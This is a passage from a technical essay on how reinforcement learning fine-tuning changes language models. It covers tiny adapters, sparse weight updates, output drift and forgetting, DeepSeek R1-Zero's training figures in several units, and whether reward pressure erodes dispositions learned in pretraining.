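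Capacity also depends on which layers the parameters are in. In the Thinking Machines experiments, an adapter with 250 million parameters on the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, did worse than one with 240 million on the layers that process each position separately.

### Thirteen trainable parameters

Morris and colleagues tried the smaller adapter, which they call TinyLoRA. An ordinary rank-1 adapter needs a row and a column for every matrix, so it can't shrink much below a few million parameters. TinyLoRA takes the two strongest directions in each weight matrix and changes how the matrix combines them. Each change is a mix of fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only how much each one contributes. The weight matrices can share these trained numbers, so 13 numbers are enough to adjust the whole model.

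They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with these results:

| Trainable parameters | GRPO | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The adapter's thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Training ran for three epochs with four rollouts per problem, giving 90,000 rollouts and up to 90,000 bits of reward. Because each problem has a single right answer, the tighter limit for groups lowers this to about 52,000 bits, still 250 times what the adapter could store. So the supply of bits was not the limit here. Accuracy rose by 15 points even though the adapter had no room for most of the information the rewards could have conveyed.

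The size of that gain is uncertain. A table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, and against that baseline, training 13 parameters would add 3.6 points instead of 15. The 88.2% comes from another team's evaluation, and the baselines may differ because the two teams prompted the model or read its answers differently. If so, much of the 15-point gain could come from learning to format answers as expected.

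The results on harder tests are more convincing. Training 13 parameters with GRPO on competition problems raised the model's score on MATH500 from 64.6% to 74.6% and on AIME 2024 from 3.3% to 16.0%. Averaged over six benchmarks, this recovered about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights, and training 196 parameters recovered 87%. These shares are approximate because the baseline and full-training scores again come from the other team.

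Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may also have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters, and they generally needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer parameters to get close to their best score. Both patterns suggest that an adapter can be tiny when the base model already has most of the ability.

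### Few bits stored, much behaviour changed

The 208 bits specify only how to change the base model into the trained model, so they describe the trained model only to someone who already has the base model. A change that takes few bits to specify can still have large effects.

Suppose a model writes out its reasoning in 10% of its answers. Raising a single logit by 4.4 increases that to 90%. This change fits in one 16-bit number, but it alters nearly every token of most answers and may greatly improve accuracy. Memorising a ten-digit phone number takes 33 bits, about twice as many, but changes the output only when someone asks for the number.

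Morris and colleagues suggest that their result has an explanation like the first case, in which the knowledge needed for GSM8K is already in the weights and training changes the style in which the model uses it, especially by making answers longer. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which forcing a base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and with the parity models that could already calculate correctly but usually skipped the calculation.

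A limit on bits doesn't limit how far a model changes. Measuring that change requires comparing the models themselves, which researchers have done by counting changed weights, measuring shifts in the output and testing for lost abilities.

### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Counting differences below 0.00001 as no change, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged.

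Repeating a run while allowing only the weights that changed the first time to change again produced almost the same model, with slightly better scores. This doesn't yet save any training, because identifying those weights requires completing the first run.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the share of weights that change depends mainly on how closely the training text resembles what the model would write itself. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, with a loss on every token, left about 90% of the weights unchanged, so the reward does not explain why the changes are sparse. Training on preferred and rejected answers from outside the model, which many researchers count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged.

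Much of the effect, however, comes from rounding. Developers usually run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format precise to two or three decimal digits. A weight in this format changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical update in reinforcement learning is about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the stored value.

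Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each update, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the changes in that copy as nearly dense. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed the same.

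Because of rounding, the learning rate also affects how many weights change, since larger updates are less likely to be rounded away. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that raising the learning rate removed most of the apparent sparsity. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that distillation left 85 to 90% of weights unchanged at a low learning rate and 52 to 60% at a higher one. Reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning because it becomes unstable at higher ones, so part of the difference in sparsity between the two methods comes from their usual learning rates.

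The fixed tolerance of 0.00001 can hide real changes in very small weights, so Zhu and colleagues also replaced it with a test for whether the stored number had changed. By this stricter test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 19% unchanged. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36 and 38%, came from two versions of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. Shorter runs from the same starting model left 46 to 54% unchanged. A long and varied run can therefore change most of the weights. The figure of 86% unchanged for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps is not directly comparable, because it comes from the looser test and from a model several hundred times larger.

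Rounding can't explain everything, because different runs also tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same base model but used different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 44% if the positions were random. They attribute this overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which keeps small updates away from the directions that matter most to its existing computations.

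These figures don't measure information. In the 13-parameter experiment, 208 bits could shift weights in every matrix of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the sparse changes in each matrix had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters because rank counts every direction, however small its contribution, so a change with one useful direction plus a little noise also has full rank. The adapter experiments show that a low-rank change is enough, but they don't test whether ordinary training produces one.

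### How far the outputs move, and what the model forgets

A model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much forgetting supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, a policy-gradient method, cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model improved at its new task, its scores on those benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

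They then looked for a quantity that would predict how much a model forgets. The size of the weight changes predicted it poorly. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, where they could train to completion many times, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. For the language models it explained 71%.

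Why would reinforcement learning move the outputs less? Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the first two are correct. Keeping only the successes leaves the first two in their old proportion, 6 to 1. The KL divergence of this new distribution q from the old one π is

Σ q(y) × log₂(q(y)/π(y)) = log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits

because q(y) is π(y)/0.7 for every correct answer. No other distribution that is always correct lies closer to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward converges to this nearest solution.

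Now suppose the developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations that always give the second answer. The model becomes just as accurate, but the divergence is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. The difference of 2.8 bits is the cost of adopting the demonstrator's choice between two equally good answers. This is Beirami's division of a demonstration into bits about the task and bits about the wording, in another form: the first 0.51 bits are the drift that success requires, and the rest is drift toward someone else's way of writing. (KL divergence depends on which model comes first, and the best predictor of forgetting uses the opposite order from this theorem. In the image experiment the two orders predicted almost equally well.)

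Two further experiments support this account. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They also tested separately the effects of training on the model's own samples and of learning from failures. Training only on the model's own successes preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while training on both good and bad outside examples caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

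### Whether the training has to be on-policy

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute the conclusion that a model must train on its own samples to retain its abilities. They argue that earlier comparisons often used settings that were too aggressive for supervised fine-tuning. In one test, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools under two settings. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task, a difference of one example on a test of 97, but preserved 9.27 points on the older abilities.

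In another test, on general-knowledge questions with Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning with carefully chosen settings matched GRPO on the new task and led to essentially no loss of performance on other tasks. This is the only direct comparison with reinforcement learning in the main experiments. Most of the other comparisons are with a form of self-distillation, which was less sensitive to its settings but could also cause heavy forgetting when they were poorly chosen.

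*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* reports a similar result for distillation from a teacher. At the same learning rate, students trained on fixed text forgot slightly less than students trained on their own rollouts in nearly every comparison. The learning rate affected forgetting more than the choice of training text did.

These findings are compatible with the idea that drift causes forgetting, since smaller steps also keep a model close to where it started. They count against the idea that only on-policy training can keep it close. Shenfeld and colleagues also varied the settings of both methods, so the two teams probably disagree because they tried different combinations of settings.

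The source of the demonstrations also matters, as expected from the three-answer example. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model lost performance on a much broader range of tasks than the Qwen model did. The Qwen model also beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on one difficult science benchmark.

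Training a model on its own samples doesn't guarantee a small drift either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) proves that in self-distillation, the teacher's target distribution is further from the base model than it needs to be for the model to succeed. This fits the earlier finding that training on a teacher's scores also changes the student's choices where they don't affect the result.

Drift predicts forgetting less reliably than the first results suggested. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found two models whose outputs had moved almost the same distance from the original, by a measure other than KL divergence, but one kept 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%. A model trained by reinforcement learning had moved equally far and forgotten almost nothing, but it had also learned little, improving from 44.8% to 47.2% on GSM8K.

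*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) identified the attention heads (components that carry information between positions) that a 3-billion-parameter model relied on to answer science questions. The model still used about 68% of the original heads after reinforcement learning and about 52% after supervised fine-tuning, although reinforcement learning changed its outputs more, as measured by KL divergence.

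I give this result little weight. The search selected about half the heads in each model, so random selections would overlap by 46 to 51%. The figure for supervised fine-tuning is barely above that. The reinforcement learning run also started from the fine-tuned model, so it would have had to restore heads that fine-tuning had displaced.

### Forgetting within a long run

Most of these studies test whether a model loses other skills during a fairly short run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tested whether longer reinforcement learning also erodes what the model learned earlier in the same run. This is plausible because GRPO gets no signal from a problem that every rollout solves, so nothing protects the solution while the model trains on other problems. If the pass rate later drops to almost zero, the model no longer produces the successes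 it needs to relearn the solution.

To isolate this effect, they saved the rollouts with positive advantages from GRPO runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, once in the original order and once shuffled. The data and settings were identical, so only the order could make a difference. For each problem they recorded the best pass rate the model had reached so far and how far it had since fallen below that. The net gain is then

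improvement at the best point − loss since then

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned more mathematics from the rollouts in their original order than in shuffled order, but kept less of it. With the original order, it gained 15.6 percentage points and lost 7.9, for a net gain of 7.7. With the shuffled order, it gained 14.0 and lost 3.6, for a net gain of 10.4. The loss was larger with the original order in all six combinations of model and task. In five of the six, the original order also reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, by up to 7.5 points.

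A rising average can hide such losses because it shows only the difference between the two terms. The benchmarks in the earlier studies can also miss them, because a model may keep its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions but no longer solve a logic puzzle that it could solve a thousand updates earlier.

Shuffling is impossible in a real reinforcement learning run because the later rollouts don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored past successes and mixed some of them into each update. In the supervised experiments, this reduced the losses in all six cases, but single-attempt accuracy rose in three and fell in three. In reinforcement learning, it reduced forgetting and left final accuracy about the same or better. The method adds the log-probability of the stored rollouts, averaged over their tokens, to the objective, which is next-token prediction on the model's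 own earlier successes.

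## One training run counted in tokens, bits and updates

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough figures to compare the two methods on a single model. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3-Base, pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In January 2025 it released R1-Zero, which it made from that base model by reinforcement learning alone. Newer models overtook both long ago, and the case is useful only for its public figures.

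### The published figures

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining used sequences of up to 4,096 tokens. The batch grew from 3,072 sequences to 15,360 over the first 469 billion tokens and then stayed at that size. A full batch therefore held 62.9 million tokens, and processing all 14.8 trillion tokens in full batches would take 235,000 updates. The smaller early batches raise the total to about 240,000 if the batch grew steadily, and to at most 265,000 otherwise.

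For R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 updates, each on 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 rollouts

Thinking Machines made the same count and got 5.3 million bits of information in the rewards, one per rollout, or about 670 kilobytes. They predicted that a small LoRA adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's results.

The model generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 updates, so training had only 650 rounds of sampling. The run went through its set of questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 different questions.

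### Estimating the length of the rollouts

DeepSeek did not state how many tokens R1-Zero generated, but it published a curve of average response length. Ord read it as rising roughly in a straight line from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 updates. At update 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, found that R1-Zero used an average of 11,000 tokens per puzzle. These puzzles differ from the training questions, so the figure is only a rough guide to the length of the last rollouts.

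| Updates | Average length (tokens) | Tokens generated | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,100 | 2,600 | 5.5 billion | 2.1 million |
| 4,101 to 8,200 | 6,900 | 14.4 billion | 2.1 million |
| 8,201 to 10,400 | 11,000 (assumed) | 12.4 billion | 1.1 million |
| Whole run | 6,100 | 32 billion | 5.3 million |

An average of 5,000 tokens per rollout fits the first 8,200 updates. Applying that average to the whole run gives 27 billion tokens, which is probably too low because the rollouts at the end were longer. If those averaged 20,000 tokens, the total would be 42 billion. Even if every rollout had reached the maximum length, the total would have been 211 billion.

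Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites an estimate of about 2 trillion tokens for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed R1-Zero. This is roughly 60 times the table's estimate for R1-Zero. Yet R1 needed less than half as much computing time as R1-Zero, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the journal version of the R1 paper.

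### Six ratios for the same two stages

According to the same supplement, R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on the type of chip that DeepSeek had used for pretraining. With that figure and the learning rates from both reports, we can compare the two stages in six units. The table gives a range in brackets where an input is uncertain.

| Unit | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
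| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 billion (27 to 42 billion) | 460 (350 to 560) |
| Maximum bits | 44 trillion (33 to 44 trillion) | 5.3 million (1.4 to 8.4 million) | 8 million (4 to 33 million) |
| Updates | 240,000 (235,000 to 265,000) | 10,400 | 23 (23 to 25) |
| Learning rate, summed over updates | 45 | 0.031 | 1,400 |
| Arithmetic operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²² (1.0 to 1.6 × 10²²) | 275 (210 to 330) |
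| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 101,000 | 26 |

The ratio is 23 in one row and 8 million in another, although every row describes the same two stages.

A token count measures how much text the model processed. It counts a token with its own target the same as a token that shares one reward with thousands of others. Even in pretraining, there were nearly twice as many targets as tokens, because DeepSeek also trained the model to predict the token after next. The extra targets had a weight of only 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and 0.1 after that.

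**Bits.** The 44 trillion figure uses Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token. The V3 report gives the finished base model's loss on the Pile, a large collection of English text, as 0.548 bits per byte. At about four bytes per token, that is 2.2 bits per token, or 33 trillion bits for all of pretraining. The true total should be higher, because the loss was larger earlier in training.

Thinking Machines' figure for the reinforcement learning limit is also uncertain. The tighter limit for questions with a single right answer is log₂ 17, or 4.1 bits, per group of 16 rollouts and 1.4 million bits for the run, but it does not cover the programming problems DeepSeek also used. DeepSeek also added a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. If both rewards are 0 or 1, their sum has three possible values and carries at most 1.58 bits per rollout,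 which raises the limit for the run to 8.4 million bits.

Dividing by GPU-hours gives about 17 million bits per GPU-hour for pretraining and about 50 for R1-Zero, a ratio of roughly 300,000. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimated that information per hour of training falls by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, a range that includes this ratio. Neither figure measures how many bits the model retained or what they were about.

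**Updates.** The two stages look most alike when counted in updates, partly because this count ignores the size of each update. DeepSeek used a learning rate of 0.00022 for the first two thirds of pretraining, about 70 times the 0.000003 it used for R1-Zero. With optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate roughly sets how far a weight can move in one update. The sum of the learning rates over all updates is therefore roughly how far a weight could travel if every update pushed it the same way. That sum was 1,400 times larger for pretraining, which had only 23 times as many updates. Real updates partly cancel, by different amounts in the two stages, so the sum doesn't measure how much the weights actually changed. A small change to the weights can also alter behaviour a great deal, as the 13-parameter experiment showed.

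**Operations and GPU-hours.** The usual estimate for training is 6 operations per token for each active parameter, and V3 has 37 billion active parameters. Reinforcement learning adds about 2 operations for generating the token and 2 for running the reference model, for a total of 10. By this estimate, pretraining performed about ten times as many useful operations per GPU-hour as reinforcement learning. Slow token-by-token generation probably accounts for much of the gap, and some chips may have stood idle while the longest rollouts finished. Reinforcement learning's share of training is therefore much larger when measured in GPU-hours than in operations, and it is smaller still when measured in tokens.

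We can infer little from any of these counts about how training changed a model, as another stage of V3's training shows. After the main pretraining, DeepSeek trained the model to handle texts of up to 128,000 tokens, up from 4,000. This took 119,000 GPU-hours and 2,000 updates of 62.9 million tokens each, or 126 billion tokens. The reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, which raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, used a quarter as many tokens and slightly less computing time, but five times as many updates.

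### Longer rollouts without more rewards

R1-Zero's second block of 4,100 updates used 2.6 times as many tokens as the first, but it had the same number of rollouts and rewards, and so the same maximum number of bits. One bit per reward is 0.002 bits per token when a rollout has 500 tokens, and 0.0001 when it has 9,000.

If every rollout had been twice as long, the run would have used 65 billion tokens instead of 32 billion, and reinforcement learning's share of all training tokens would have risen from 0.22% to 0.43%. The number of updates and the limit of 5.3 million bits would have stayed the same, so the larger token share would not mean that the training signal had doubled.

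The rewards may even have become less informative as the rollouts grew. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. By the formula for pass-or-fail rewards, a result carries 0.99 bits on average at the first pass rate and 0.47 at the second. On the easier problems, accuracy soon reached 90 to 95%, where a result carries 0.3 to 0.5 bits. These are test problems, but training questions of similar difficulty would follow the same pattern.

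The extra tokens probably helped the model solve problems. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes accuracy and response length rising together as a known feature of this kind of training. The model learned to write longer responses, but the added length does not give it more feedback to learn from.

Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, released a few months after R1-Zero, is a second example on a much smaller scale. Epoch AI counts 90 updates, each with 64 problems and 8 rollouts per problem.

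| Model | Updates | Rollouts | Tokens generated | Pretraining tokens per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 10,400 | 5.3 million | 32 billion | 460 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90 | 46,080 | 460 million | over 10,000 |

The last figure follows from Epoch AI's estimate that this stage took less than 0.01% of the computation used for pretraining, assuming the same number of operations per token in both. At one bit per rollout, the rewards would fit in 6 kilobytes. The token count is again the least certain figure, because Epoch AI took the average length of 10,000 tokens from the middle of a graph. If the true average was 5,000, the token count halves, but the numbers of updates and rollouts stay the same. The 90 updates don't account for all of the model's reasoning ability, because Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

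### From a share of training to human dispositions

People use such shares to argue about a model's character as well as its abilities. Pretraining text comes mostly from people, so a model that predicts it well also learns human habits, goals and values. One argument is that reinforcement learning should leave these dispositions mostly intact if it is only a small part of training. The reverse argument is that a large share would replace them with whatever earns reward.

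Both sides appear in the discussion of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, on the forum LessWrong. One participant argues that pretraining supplies goals as well as knowledge. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once the model has tools, the same kind of prediction can become goal-directed action that still reflects how people behave. The opposing view there is that nobody has a reasonable bound on how fast reinforcement learning dilutes a model's niceness. (That objection concerns niceness from fine-tuning and human feedback, but nobody has given a bound for dispositions from pretraining either.)

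A share of training can't be used to set the bound, because the share depends so heavily on the unit. Reinforcement learning made up about 0.2% of R1-Zero's training tokens, 4% of its updates and GPU-hours, and 0.00001% of its maximum bits. The published figures don't show which of these shares, if any, predicts the loss of a disposition.

What matters more is whether the disposition affects the reward. Suppose a model shows some habit, such as admitting doubt, in a fraction h of its rollouts. It passes with probability a when it shows the habit and b when it does not. If the habit is a single choice with its own logit, the policy gradient changes that logit on average by

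h(1 − h)(a − b)

per rollout. In the earlier example of a model that checks its result half the time, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.125. Rollout length does not appear in the formula. A habit that lowers the pass rate by 50 percentage points declines ten times as fast as one that lowers it by 5, so a short run can remove the first while a much longer run leaves most of the second.

If a equals b, the average change is zero however long training lasts. This is less reliable in a real model than in the formula, because many habits depend on the same weights and training one can shift another. Noise can also change a habit that has no effect on the reward. The share of reinforcement learning in training, whether small or large, is therefore not enough to determine whether a disposition survives.

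Another problem with the inference from a large share is that the same share of computing time can produce very different numbers of rewards, depending on the length of the rollouts. Suppose DeepSeek had used as many GPU-hours for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, about 26 times what it used for R1-Zero. It could have generated 140 million rollouts of the same length, or 5.3 million rollouts each 26 times as long. (This assumes the same time per token, although longer texts take somewhat more.) In both cases reinforcement learning would take half the computing time and about 5% of the tokens, but the first run would have 26 times as many rewards as the second. By the formula, it would also put 26 times as much total pressure on a habit that affects success, as long as h, a and b stay about the same.

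Two details of DeepSeek's training complicate the inference from a small share. First, every 400 updates, DeepSeek replaced the reference model in GRPO's drift penalty with the latest version of R1-Zero. The penalty could therefore slow drift within each interval but did not limit the total drift from the pretrained model. DeepSeek said it did this because a model may need to move far from its starting point over thousands of updates.

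Second, the V3 base model may have learned some of its dispositions from AI models that had already been through reinforcement learning, rather than from human writing. DeepSeek trained it on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add AI-written text, but it noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

One DeepSeek experiment directly tested whether a habit from human text survives reinforcement learning. People usually write a passage in one language, but R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with and without an extra reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. The model's language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 updates without that reward but stayed stable with it. Accuracy in mathematics was about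 the same in the two runs, and accuracy in programming was slightly lower with the extra reward.

The two runs were of similar length, so the share of reinforcement learning can hardly explain why one model kept the habit and the other gradually lost it. The difference came from a term in the reward. Language is easy to check because a program can count the words. To find out whether honesty or concern for others had survived reinforcement learning, a developer would need a test for that trait and would have to run it before and after.
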